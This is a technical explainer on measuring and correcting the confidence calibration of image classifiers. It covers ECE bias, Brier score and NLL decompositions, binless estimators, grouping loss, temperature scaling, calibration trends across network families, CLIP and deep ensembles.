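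$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}(p_m - a_m)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}(a_m - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is the squared calibration error, so lower is better despite its name. Resolution is higher when the network's confidence levels separate images it gets right more often from those it gets right less often. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy, and is 0.09 for all three networks. A's nine-point gap adds 0.0081, which brings its score to 0.0981. B and C have no calibration error. B's resolution of 0.010 lowers its score to 0.080, while C has zero resolution and scores 0.09.

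On real networks, the tester has to bin the predictions or fit a curve to them before using the decomposition. Otherwise, if every image has its own confidence value, each group contains one image, and Lane points out that resolution and uncertainty then cancel and "reliability" equals the whole score. Binning and curve fitting bring back the problems of estimating ECE.

The main difference between NLL and the Brier score is that NLL penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Each of A's 100 errors has a loss of 4.6, and together they account for 0.46 of A's NLL of 0.470. At a confidence of 0.999, the loss per error would be 6.9, and at exactly 1 it would be infinite. The Brier score's squared error never exceeds 1. NLL is therefore better at detecting extreme overconfidence, but a few mislabeled test images can dominate it.

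The Brier score and NLL reward accuracy as well as calibration, so a good score on either is not evidence of calibration. Suppose a fourth network gives every image 99% confidence and is right on 95% of them. It is overconfident by four points, but its Brier score is 0.049, well below the 0.080 of the perfectly calibrated network B.

### An excellent ECE from a useless confidence

Network C may look like a contrived case, but anybody can turn a real classifier into something like it. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, did this to a popular vision transformer trained on ImageNet. They measured its accuracy on 10,000 images and used that one number as its confidence for every prediction. The predicted labels stayed the same, and the rest of the probability went in equal parts to the other 999 classes. They then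 compared this "mean replacement" with the original network and with temperature scaling on 40,000 other images:

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.14% | 9.42% | 0.654 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 2.59% | 0.568 | 0.220 |
| Mean replacement | 85.14% | 0.18% | 1.447 | 0.275 |

Mean replacement would look like a breakthrough in a paper that reported only accuracy and ECE. Chidambaram and Ge found that several influential calibration papers report little beyond these two metrics, though they do not dispute those papers' findings, many of which later work has confirmed. They recommend reporting a proper score alongside any calibration error.

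The NLL and Brier columns here score all 1,000 probabilities, so the equal split among the other classes also worsens both scores. Most of the rise in NLL comes from that split rather than from the loss of a useful confidence score. When the top answer is wrong, the true class has a probability of only about 0.015%, which gives that image an NLL of 8.8.

ECE can also undervalue a good method. *JUCAL*, a 2026 paper on calibrating ensembles, reports that calibrate-then-pool, a method simpler than its own, came second overall on the other metrics but was among the worst on ECE.

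### Why a calibrated network gets an ECE above zero

Suppose a perfectly calibrated network gives each of 1,000 test images a confidence close to 0.8, and the tester sorts them into 15 bins of equal size. Each bin holds about 67 images. The accuracy in a bin varies by chance around 0.8, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 67} \approx 0.049$, and its average distance from 0.8 is about 0.04. ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so a bin that is too high by luck cannot offset one that is too low. The measured ECE is therefore about 0.04, although the true calibration error is zero. With $M$ bins and confidence near $p$, the expected value is roughly

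$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)\,M}{\pi n}}$$

A perfectly calibrated network's measured expected calibration error (ECE) can fall from about 0.04 with 1,000 images to about 0.006 with 50,000. It also depends on the network's confidence. If another perfectly calibrated network gave all 1,000 images a confidence near 0.99, its measured ECE would be about 0.01. On the same 1,000 images and with the same bins, the two networks' measured ECEs would differ by about 0.03, even though both are perfectly calibrated.

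Bootstrapping, which repeats the measurement on resampled versions of the test set, shows how much the ECE varies but does not remove its upward bias.

Roelofs and colleagues measured the bias under realistic conditions by fitting smooth curves to the confidences and accuracies of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. They drew artificial test sets from these curves and compared the estimated calibration error with the true error, which the curves fixed. They used a root-mean-square version of ECE, which gives more weight to large gaps. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated networks, where the estimate could still be off by 2 points with 5,000 images. Equal-mass bins consistently gave less biased estimates than the usual equal-width bins.

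They also proposed choosing the number of bins by adding equal-mass bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. They then asked which of three recalibration methods looked best for each of the ten networks. The usual ECE matched their reference answer for three networks, and the new version matched it for seven. This comparison favours the new version somewhat, because the reference curves also assume that accuracy rises with confidence. The evidence for equal-mass bins is stronger, since the result held on all three datasets and for each type of binned estimator they tried.

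Using very few bins reduces the upward bias but creates a downward one. Take a bin in which half the images have a confidence of 0.81 and are right 78% of the time, and the other half have 0.89 and are right 92% of the time. Confidence and accuracy both average 0.85, so the bin shows no gap, although every confidence in it is off by three points. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, put both effects into one bound. For $M$ equal-width bins, the expected distance between the measured ECE and the true error is at most

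$$\frac{1+L}{M} + \sqrt{\frac{2M\ln 2}{n}}$$

where $L$ limits how steeply accuracy can change with confidence. More bins shrink the first term and enlarge the second. The best compromise is for the number of bins to grow with the cube root of the number of images, and the remaining error then shrinks so slowly that halving it takes eight times as many images. The bound is too loose to correct an actual measurement: in the example with 1,000 images its second term is 0.14, against a bias of 0.04. But the two opposing effects mean that a measured ECE is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true one, even on average.

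### Measuring without bins

Two methods from 2026 avoid bins. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, consider a network miscalibrated if somebody could improve its probabilities without looking at the images again, for example by replacing every 99% with 90%. They split the test set into five parts and fit a recalibration function on four of them. For each image in the fifth part, they use the function only to determine whether the network's confidence is too high or too low. If it is too high, they record the confidence minus the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and if it is too low, they record the outcome minus the confidence. They repeat this for each part and average the results.

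For network A, the function would return "too high", and 0.99 minus the outcome averages 0.09, which is the true error. For a calibrated network, the average is close to zero whichever direction the function returns. A wrong direction subtracts a real gap instead of adding it, so the expected estimate can never exceed the true error. Binned ECE in effect also sets a direction for each bin, but bases it on the measured outcomes, so the gap always comes out positive.

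Berta and colleagues tested V-ECE on the predictions of 344 real classifiers, drawing new labels from known probabilities so that they knew the true calibration error. With two classes, most estimators that fit and score on the same data overestimated the error on 69% to 98% of the draws, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of V-ECE. V-ECE can also split the error into overconfidence and underconfidence. With more than two classes, it was the most accurate of five estimators but typically recovered only about 70% of the true error, so a low value does not prove that a network is calibrated.

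The gain is smaller for what most vision papers measure, which is whether confidence matches the share of correct answers. In this two-class problem, equal-mass ECE was about as accurate as the standard V-ECE. Estimators that reuse the data were even better at ranking models by calibration error. All the classifiers worked on tabular data, not images, and many were already well calibrated.

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, sort the test predictions by confidence and compare each one with its neighbour. With the predictions in that order, their measure, rankECE, is

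$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(r_i - \hat{p}_i)(r_{i+1} - \hat{p}_{i+1})$$

Neighbouring predictions have almost the same confidence, but chance affects whether each one is correct independently. For each pair, the measure multiplies the two differences between confidence and correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). In a calibrated network these products average zero. If the network is overconfident by nine percentage points at every confidence level, they average 0.0081, the square of the gap. The expected value never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and it is zero only for a perfectly calibrated network.

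In simulations, rankECE came closer to the true calibration error than binned estimates did, especially when the gap between confidence and accuracy changed direction many times. It also did better on four language models that classify product reviews as positive or negative, though the value treated as true was a corrected binned estimate from 50,000 reviews. But it is less sensitive to simple errors. With 1,000 images at confidences near 0.8, its test for perfect calibration needs a constant gap of about nine points before the expected value reaches the usual 5% significance threshold. Comparing average confidence with accuracy would reach that threshold at about 2.5 points.

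Chatterjee and Barber also state that, without assumptions about how accuracy changes with confidence, no estimator of calibration error can be guaranteed to be accurate, however many images the tester has. Suppose all confidences lie very close to 0.8 and no value occurs twice. In one case, each answer has an 80% chance of being right, so the network is calibrated. In the other, the exact confidence determines the outcome. Answers with confidence 0.80013 are always right, those with 0.80014 are always wrong, and so on in an irregular pattern that makes 80% of answers right overall. The test results look the same in both cases, but the squared calibration error is 0 in the first and $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ in the second, so any estimate must be off by at least 0.08 in one of them.

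Real networks are unlikely to behave like the second case. If accuracy changes reasonably smoothly with confidence, the bias of rankECE shrinks in proportion to the number of images. But every published calibration error relies on some assumption of this kind, including those computed without bins.

### Errors that cancel between groups

Even the exact calibration error would not reveal mistakes that cancel out between groups of images. Suppose the eye clinic uses two cameras, and the network assigns a confidence of 0.8 to 500 photographs from each. It is right on 95% of those from the old camera and 65% of those from the new one. That is 800 right answers out of 1,000, so the ECE is zero, yet the confidence is 15 points too low for the old camera's photographs and 15 points too high for the new camera's. If the clinic later takes 80% of its photographs with the new camera, accuracy at this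 confidence will drop to 71%, although the network has not changed.

The spread of true accuracy among predictions with equal confidence causes what statisticians call grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use a decomposition of proper scores that separates it from calibration error:

$$\text{expected score} = \text{calibration loss} + \text{grouping loss} + \text{irreducible loss}$$

For the Brier score, grouping loss is the variance of the true chances within each confidence level. In the clinic it is $0.15^2 = 0.0225$. If only the camera matters, calibration loss is zero, and the total of 0.16 is the sum of 0.0225 of grouping loss and 0.1375 of loss that no model could avoid. The split cannot be worked out from the total alone, because a model whose probabilities are all exactly right could also have a Brier score of 0.16.

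Grouping loss also explains the difference between networks B and C. If they make the same mistakes, C assigns the same confidence to two groups of images that it classifies correctly 95% and 70% of the time. This adds a grouping loss of 0.010, equal to the difference in resolution between B and C.

Nobody knows the true probability that a network is right about a given image, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower limit on grouping loss. Among images with similar confidence, they use a decision tree, which splits data by simple rules, to find regions of the network's internal features where accuracy differs. They define the regions on one part of the data, measure accuracy on the rest, and subtract the differences that chance and binning would create. They tested 15 networks trained on ImageNet. Most had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos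 and other renditions of ImageNet classes, but little or none was found on ordinary ImageNet photographs. This is reassuring for familiar images, but because the estimate is a lower limit, there may be groups that the tree failed to find.

Recalibration did not help. Afterward, one network, ConvNeXt, was well calibrated overall but still strongly overconfident on some kinds of images and underconfident on others. The clinic example shows why, since a correction based only on the confidence score has to adjust a 0.8 the same way for both cameras.

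If a tester knows which groups matter, a separate reliability diagram for each will expose miscalibration within them. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) presents a method for finding groups that nobody has defined in advance. The method learns to place inputs with similar calibration errors close together, then averages the errors in each neighbourhood. The first test used artificial data with three clusters, where predictions made at a confidence of 0.8 had true probabilities of about 60%, 80% and 92%. The overall reliability diagram looked nearly perfect, but the method's estimates of the calibration errors had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors. The real-world tests used language models, so the method's value for images is still unknown.

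### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At which confidence levels is the network overconfident or underconfident? | Reliability diagram | Noisy where there are few images |
| How far is confidence from accuracy on average? | Equal-mass ECE or V-ECE | Can be zero when every image gets the same confidence |
| Are the probabilities of the other classes right? | Classwise ECE | Needs many images per class |
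| Which network gives better probabilities overall? | Brier score or NLL | Mixes calibration with accuracy |
| Do errors cancel between groups? | A reliability diagram per group, or grouping loss | Needs known groups or the network's internal features |
| Are wrong answers less confident than right ones? | AUROC, or the error rate as the network answers fewer images | Ignores whether the percentages are right |

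The choice of measure is easiest when comparing recalibration methods for the same network. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of nearly 2,000 experiments, about 40 of them on image classifiers, recommends measuring how much each method improves a proper score. All the methods start from the same predictions, so differences in the original network's accuracy cannot distort the comparison. A method also scores worse if it destroys useful distinctions between images. By this standard, mean replacement made the ImageNet network worse, raising its Brier score from 0.227 to 0.275.

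A claim about calibration is more convincing when several measures agree than when it rests on ECE alone. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested image classifiers on kinds of objects that were missing from their training data but belonged to familiar classes. ECE rose by 5 to 28 points, and using equal-mass bins changed that increase by at most 0.7 points. NLL and the Brier score also rose for every model. Lower accuracy alone could have raised those two scores, so the equal-mass result is more direct evidence that the models were more overconfident on these objects.

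## Are accurate image classifiers calibrated, and does a simple correction fix them?

An image classifier's accuracy does not predict whether it is well calibrated, overconfident or underconfident. Accurate networks were overconfident in a 2017 comparison, well calibrated in one from 2021 and underconfident in one from 2025, and these results can all be right. Temperature scaling corrects most of the error, whether overconfidence or underconfidence, provided that the new images resemble the ones used to fit it.

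### Temperature scaling step by step

Temperature scaling adjusts a network after training and leaves its weights alone. It has four steps:

1. Set aside labelled images that the network did not train on. Guo and colleagues used 5,000 for CIFAR-100 and 25,000 for ImageNet. The existing validation set will do.
2. Run the network on these images once and store the logits.
3. Find the number $T$, the temperature, that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on them when every logit is divided by $T$.
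4. Divide the logits of every new image by the same $T$ before applying softmax.

The corrected probability of class $k$ is

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and a temperature below 1 raises it. Suppose a network with two classes gives every held-out image the logits 4 and 0. Its confidence is always 98%, but only 80% of its predictions are right. Its NLL is 0.82 at $T = 1$ and falls to a minimum of 0.50 at $T = 2.89$, where its confidence is 80%.

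Temperature scaling divides all logits by the same positive number, $T$. This keeps them in the same order, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved that among all methods that multiply the logits by a matrix and add constants, temperature scaling is the only one that never changes a predicted label. They also showed that the loss is a convex function of $1/T$, so a search for the best $T$ cannot get stuck in a worse local minimum. Guo and colleagues found $T$ in about ten iterations, which took a fraction of a second.

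The method also works when only the probabilities are available, for example from a commercial service that does not release logits. Raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the values to sum to one gives exactly the same result.

Temperature scaling can fail if the held-out set is too small. When the network labels every held-out image correctly, the loss keeps falling as the temperature $T$ approaches zero, and the fit pushes every confidence towards 100%. A network with 98% accuracy has a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 50 images. Mattei and Loureiro suggest adding a mild penalty to the fit or keeping $T$ at or above 1. The second safeguard prevents the fit from correcting an underconfident network, which needs a temperature below 1.

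### Corrections with more freedom

A single temperature cannot raise some confidences and lower others, so researchers have tried more flexible corrections. Histogram binning sorts predictions into bins and replaces each probability with the share of held-out cases in its bin that were positive. Isotonic regression also fits a step function, but it sets the step boundaries from the data, and the corrected probability never falls as the original one rises. Spline calibration fits a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces.

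These methods were designed for two classes. With more classes, developers often fit one curve per class and rescale the results to sum to one, which can change the predicted label. Matrix scaling handles all classes together by multiplying the logits by a fitted matrix and adding a fitted constant for each class. Guo and colleagues compared these corrections on a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100:

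| Correction | ECE | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.53% | 27.83% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.26% | 27.83% |
| Histogram binning | 2.66% | 34.78% |
| Isotonic regression | 4.99% | 28.41% |
| Matrix scaling | 25.49% | 38.77% |

Matrix scaling made calibration worse than no correction. With 100 classes it has 10,100 parameters to fit, and Guo and colleagues had only 5,000 held-out images, so it overfitted. They also tried vector scaling, which fits a separate multiplier for each class, but the multipliers came out nearly equal. They concluded that simple models correct miscalibration best.

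CalArena, a 2026 benchmark by Berta and colleagues, qualifies that conclusion. It tested dozens of corrections and scored each by its win rate, the share of rival methods it beat on the Brier score. On 20 experiments with multiclass image classifiers, structured matrix scaling had a win rate of almost 95%, while the uncorrected networks were below 20%. Structured matrix scaling fits as many parameters as ordinary matrix scaling, but its penalties against overfitting depend on the number of classes and held-out images. Ordinary matrix scaling barely improved on temperature scaling across the multiclass benchmarks. Flexibility therefore helps when the method also controls overfitting. However, a method can have a high win rate even if its improvements are very small.

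Spline calibration ranked fourth overall in both the two-class and the multiclass benchmarks. It beat structured matrix scaling more often than not on tabular datasets with three classes, but fell far behind on image datasets with many classes. Binning methods did well on ECE but often made the Brier score worse. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) also points out that isotonic regression can give a class a probability of exactly zero, which makes the NLL infinite if that class is the true one.

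### Overconfident networks in 2017

Guo and colleagues trained convolutional networks, which detect patterns by sliding small filters across an image, on six image datasets. They measured ECE with 15 equal-width bins. In their best-known comparison, LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, mislabelled 44.9% of CIFAR-100 test images and had an ECE of 4.9%. The ResNet mislabelled only 27.8%, but its ECE was 16.5%.

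The contrast is even larger when ECE is divided by each network's error rate, which is the ECE it would have had with full confidence in every answer. This ratio was 59% for the ResNet and 11% for LeNet. On CIFAR-10 the ECEs were much closer, at 4.6% for the ResNet and 3.0% for LeNet, but the ResNet made far fewer errors than LeNet, so the ratios were 74% and 19%.

Temperature scaling cut the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 to 1.3%. NLL, which is computed without bins, also fell from 1.50 to 1.04, so the improvement was not an artifact of ECE's binning. On ImageNet, the ECE of a 152-layer ResNet fell from 5.5% to 1.9%. Temperature scaling improved every image network tested, including one for house numbers whose ECE was already only 0.4%.

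The experiment showed that an accurate network can be badly calibrated. It was weaker evidence for a general trend, because LeNet and the ResNet differ in almost every design and training choice. The largest calibration errors came from CIFAR-100, where networks learned 100 classes from 45,000 tiny images. On ImageNet, with 1.3 million training images, the uncorrected ECEs were 5% to 6%.

### Calibrated networks in 2021

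Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested whether the trend held for later designs. They collected 180 models from 16 families, where a family is usually one design in several sizes. They fitted temperatures on 10,000 ImageNet validation images, tested on the other 40,000, and measured ECE with 100 equal-mass bins.

Three recent model families, Vision Transformers (ViT), MLP-Mixer and BiT, were more accurate and better calibrated than older networks, even before temperature scaling. ViT splits an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another. MLP-Mixer also works on patches but uses simpler layers, and BiT is a family of large ResNets. All three were first trained on large labelled datasets (pretraining) and then on ImageNet.

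Within most families, the larger and more accurate models were slightly worse calibrated. In one ViT comparison, the larger model had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 1.7%, while the smaller had an error rate of 19.4% and an ECE of 1.0%. Guo and colleagues reported a trend in the same direction, but the effect here is small. ResNeXt-WSL was an exception, as its larger models were both more accurate and better calibrated. Model family mattered more than size. At the same accuracy, ViT models were better calibrated than BiT models, and changing the size of a BiT model did not close that gap.

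Minderer and colleagues also compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. After temperature scaling, a small BiT model had an ECE of 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85% respectively, and a larger one had 2.7%, 3.1% and 2.4%. More pretraining data raised accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration. Longer pretraining made models more accurate but slightly worse calibrated.

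They suggest that architecture is a major cause of the differences between families, since two of the best-calibrated families do not use convolutions. The evidence is indirect. They ruled out model size and amount of pretraining as full explanations, but the families also differ in other parts of their training.

EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was strongly underconfident, with a best temperature below 1, and was the only family they examined that had been trained with label smoothing. To test the connection, they trained another EfficientNet with different amounts of smoothing. More smoothing lowered confidence, and some smoothing gave the lowest ECE before correction. After temperature scaling, the model trained without smoothing was best calibrated. They therefore recommend training without label smoothing and correcting the confidence afterwards.

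### Underconfident networks in 2025

By 2025, underconfidence was no longer unusual. In a comparison of six pretrained ImageNet classifiers that year, the newer and more accurate ones tended to have larger calibration errors. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for a Vision Transformer.

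ConvNeXt's calibration error was mostly underconfidence. If it was entirely underconfidence, the network's average confidence was about 77%, nine points below its accuracy. A system that referred low-confidence predictions to a human would send many correct answers for review.

Temperature scaling, which takes seconds, lowered ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021. The Vision Transformer had the lower ECE before correction, so a developer who chose between them on that basis would have picked the network that was less accurate and, once both were corrected, slightly worse calibrated. The Swin Transformer hardly improved with any of the corrections. On ordinary ImageNet images, isotonic regression and splines did better than temperature scaling.

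Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know Calibration, Cascading, and Cleaning*. They fitted a temperature for EVA-02-Large, one of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers, on half of the validation images and tested it on the other half. Scaling reduced the model's ECE from 26.2% to 3.0%. Because the model labels about 90% of ImageNet images correctly, overconfidence could account for at most 10 points of the original error, so at least 16 points must have been underconfidence.

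### Why the three comparisons do not conflict

The uncorrected errors vary widely, but after temperature scaling most of the difference disappears:

| Network and test images | Source | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | Guo and colleagues | 55.1% | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | Guo and colleagues | 72.2% | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | Guo and colleagues | 77.7% | 5.5% | 1.9% |
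| Vision Transformer, ImageNet | 2025 comparison | 81.8% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 2025 comparison | 86.2% | 9.4% | 1.6% |
| EVA-02-Large, ImageNet | Hao and colleagues | about 90% | 26.2% | 3.0% |

Training recipes explain part of the disagreement. The 2017 networks fit each dataset so closely that their confidence exceeded their accuracy. Many later recipes include label smoothing and heavy image alterations such as blending, which can lower confidence too far and leave networks underconfident. Minderer and colleagues' smoothing experiment supports this account, but nobody has isolated the cause for ConvNeXt or EVA-02. That would require retraining these large models with one ingredient changed at a time.

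ECE doesn't show this change because it averages the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy. Some accurate networks had a high ECE in both 2017 and 2025, but the cause was overconfidence in 2017 and underconfidence in 2025.

The results also depend on which models are tested. Minderer and colleagues based their conclusion on ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT. If they had studied only EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, they would have reported underconfidence already in 2021. Vision Transformers were fairly well calibrated in both the 2021 and 2025 comparisons. The two studies therefore agree on the models they share, and the newer result comes mainly from adding newer designs.

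Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against error rate for many BiT models after temperature scaling and found a nearly straight line that sloped up or down depending on the number of bins. With 100 bins and 40,000 images, a perfectly calibrated network with confidence near 80% on every image would get an ECE of about 1.6% by chance, and one with confidence near 90% would get about 1.2%. With 15 bins, these figures would be only 0.6% and 0.5%. Real networks spread their confidences more widely, which reduces this bias, but using many bins still inflates ECE less for the more accurate network.

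This bias is too small to explain an ECE of 16.5% or 26.2%, but it is large enough to determine the ranking of networks with ECEs between 1% and 3%, where most networks end up after temperature scaling. Minderer and colleagues therefore looked at accuracy and calibration together. The set of models that no other model beat on both measures rarely changed with the number of bins.

A developer can therefore infer little about calibration from accuracy. Within a family, more accurate models are often slightly worse calibrated before correction, but across families they can be better or worse calibrated. The training recipe is more useful, because heavy label smoothing is a reason to expect underconfidence and long training without it is a reason to expect overconfidence. Even then, the developer has to measure the size of the error on held-out images. For familiar images, developers seldom need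 to give up accuracy for calibration, since temperature scaling improves calibration without reducing accuracy.

### Models that match images with text

CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021, does zero-shot classification, meaning it classifies images without training on the specific classes. It learned from images paired with text. One part of the model turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a phrase such as "a photo of a cat". To classify an image, CLIP compares its numbers with those for one phrase per class and picks the closest match.

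*Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for its probabilities. If $s_i$ is the cosine similarity between the image and the phrase for class $i$, a number between −1 and 1, then

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\tau s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}}$$

CLIP's confidence already depends on a temperature, $\tau$, which it learned during pretraining by matching images with text, not from the classes a user later lists. According to *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026), applying $\tau$ amounts to dividing each similarity by 0.01, or multiplying it by 100. If an image has a similarity of 0.28 to "cat" and 0.26 to "dog", and these are the only options, CLIP gives "cat" a probability of 88%. Without $\tau$, it would be 50.5%.

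Even so, Minderer and colleagues found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy on ImageNet. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar result on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected by closely following the original ImageNet procedure. A version of CLIP had an accuracy of 60.9% and an ECE of 3.1%. Its uncorrected confidence was closer to its accuracy than ConvNeXt's was, although it was far less accurate than ConvNeXt.

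Attempts to make CLIP more accurate can worsen its calibration. Test-time prompt tuning adapts the model to each new image. It makes several altered copies of the image, averages the predictions for them, and adjusts the text prompt to make that average less spread out. This pushes the model to be more certain, whether or not its answer is right. On ImageNet-V2, it raised accuracy from 60.9% to 62.7%, but ECE rose from 3.1% to 11.6%. TPS, another test-time method applied to the same underlying model, reached 64.3% accuracy with an ECE of 28.5%.

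Temperature scaling is harder to apply here because a method that adapts to one unlabelled image at a time has no labelled validation set on which to fit a temperature (*Bridging the Confidence Gap*). *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* tried fitting the temperature on labelled source data, which lowered the ECE of prompt tuning from 11.6% to 6.3%. The paper's own correction, guided by CLIP's uncertainty before adaptation, kept the gain in accuracy and reached an ECE of 4.2%, but this was still above the original model's 3.1%.

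Image-text models respond differently to temperature scaling. *Language as a Label* (2025) compared several on a small set of photographs of everyday postures. OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP 2 are trained to score each candidate text for an image relative to the others, much as softmax does with classes. A single shared temperature brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. SigLIP, which scores each image-text pair independently, remained less well calibrated at that temperature, but its scores are flatter and may need a separate one. The dataset is too small and specialised to rank these models in general.

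### What one temperature cannot repair

Temperature scaling fits a single temperature to all held-out images, so the correction may not suit every confidence level. In the two-class example, the temperature of 2.89 turned a confidence of 98% into 80%. It would also turn a confidence of 88%, from logits of 2 and 0, into 67%. If the network had been right on 88% of those images, the correction would have made it underconfident on them by 21 points. On CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues found that one temperature brought every bin of the ResNet close to the diagonal of the reliability diagram. The Swin Transformer responded poorly to temperature scaling, which suggests that other networks may need more than one parameter.

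The fitted temperature also depends on the labels. Hao and colleagues looked for mistakes in ImageNet's labels by finding images on which two strong networks disagreed with the recorded answer. Human checkers examined a sample of these images and judged the label faulty in about two thirds of those that an established method had not flagged. Removing the suspect images raised the accuracy of a pair of EVA-02 networks from 90.1% to 96.3%, though some of that rise came from removing hard images that were correctly labelled. Wrong labels make confident correct answers look like confident mistakes, which raises the fitted temperature and lowers the confidence.

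Ambiguous images can make temperature scaling raise a network's confidence instead of lowering it. Suppose 100 held-out pictures are like the coarse one that 59% of people call a cat, and the dataset records only the majority answer. A network that always answers "cat" is then right on all 100, so fitting a temperature on these pictures alone would push its confidence towards 100%. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies this as a failure of the method's assumption that one class is correct, when the right answer is a spread of plausible labels.

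Changing the temperature cannot recover the disagreement that the majority vote removed. Developers need to collect several judgments per image and use all of them. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* describes earlier work of this kind on CIFAR-10S, for which each annotator gave probabilities instead of a single label. Networks trained on the individual annotators' answers were better calibrated than those trained on one combined label per image.

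## What does an ensemble reveal that one network does not?

Temperature scaling corrects a network's confidence using only that network's logits. A deep ensemble also uses the predictions of other networks trained on the same task from different random starts. If the networks disagree about an image, a confident answer from any one of them depends partly on chance. Averaging their predictions usually improves accuracy, but it also lowers confidence, so an ensemble may need recalibrating just as a single network does.

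### How a deep ensemble works

The standard recipe comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*:

1. Take $M$ copies of the same network and give each one different random initial weights. The recommended default is five.
2. Train each copy separately on the whole training set, with the images in a different random order, using a proper scoring rule such as cross-entropy as the loss.
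3. Run each new image through all $M$ networks and apply softmax to each set of logits.
4. Average the probabilities, $\bar{p} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m$, and predict the class with the highest average.

Older ensemble methods often train each member on a random resample of the data. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct images, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their networks worse. Random initial weights and a random order of training data created enough variety without it.

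The drawback of an ensemble is that five members need five times the training computation and storage of one network, and five passes per image, according to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025). Training and running the members in parallel saves time but not computation.

In the original ImageNet experiment, most of the benefit came from the first few members:

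| Members | Error | NLL | Brier score (summed over classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 | 0.294 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 | 0.280 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 | 0.275 |

An ensemble of five networks achieved 88% of the reduction in error and 88% of the reduction in NLL that an ensemble of ten did. Both scores also depend on accuracy, so they do not show whether calibration improved.

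Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tested networks trained only on handwritten digits with images of letters. The more networks they averaged, the more widely the ensemble spread its probability over the digits, as it should when no digit is correct. The networks agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1, so agreement doesn't guarantee that an image belongs to a class the networks were trained on.

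### Two kinds of 50%

The entropy formula given earlier splits an ensemble's total uncertainty into the average entropy of its members and their disagreement, the mutual information. Suppose two networks judge whether a retinal photograph shows disease, and their average is 50%:

| Members' probability of disease | Average | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
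| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |

In the first case, a clinic with only one of the networks would see the same 50% and know that the prediction was doubtful. In the second, it would see either 95% or 5%, depending on which random start it had trained, and would not know from that one output that another start might have given the opposite answer.

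Disagreement also determines how much averaging helps. For the Brier score summed over classes, the improvement over the average member is exactly the variance of the members' predictions:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\text{Brier}(p_m) - \text{Brier}(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\lVert p_m - \bar{p}\rVert^2$$

In the second case, one member scores 0.005 and the other 1.805, an average of 0.905. The ensemble scores 0.5 whether or not the patient is ill, and the difference of 0.405 is the variance. Variance is never negative, so the ensemble's score is never worse than the average of its members' scores. The same is true of NLL, though the size of the gain follows a different formula. If the members make identical predictions, the ensemble gains nothing.

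### Why averaging lowers confidence

Suppose three networks classify a picture. Two give cat 80% and dog 20%, and the third gives dog 80% and cat 20%. Every member has a confidence of 80%, but the ensemble's answer is cat at 60%. In general,

$$\max_k \bar{p}_k \le \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \max_k p_{m,k}$$

because no member gives the ensemble's choice more probability than it gives its own favourite. The two sides are equal only when the members share a top class.

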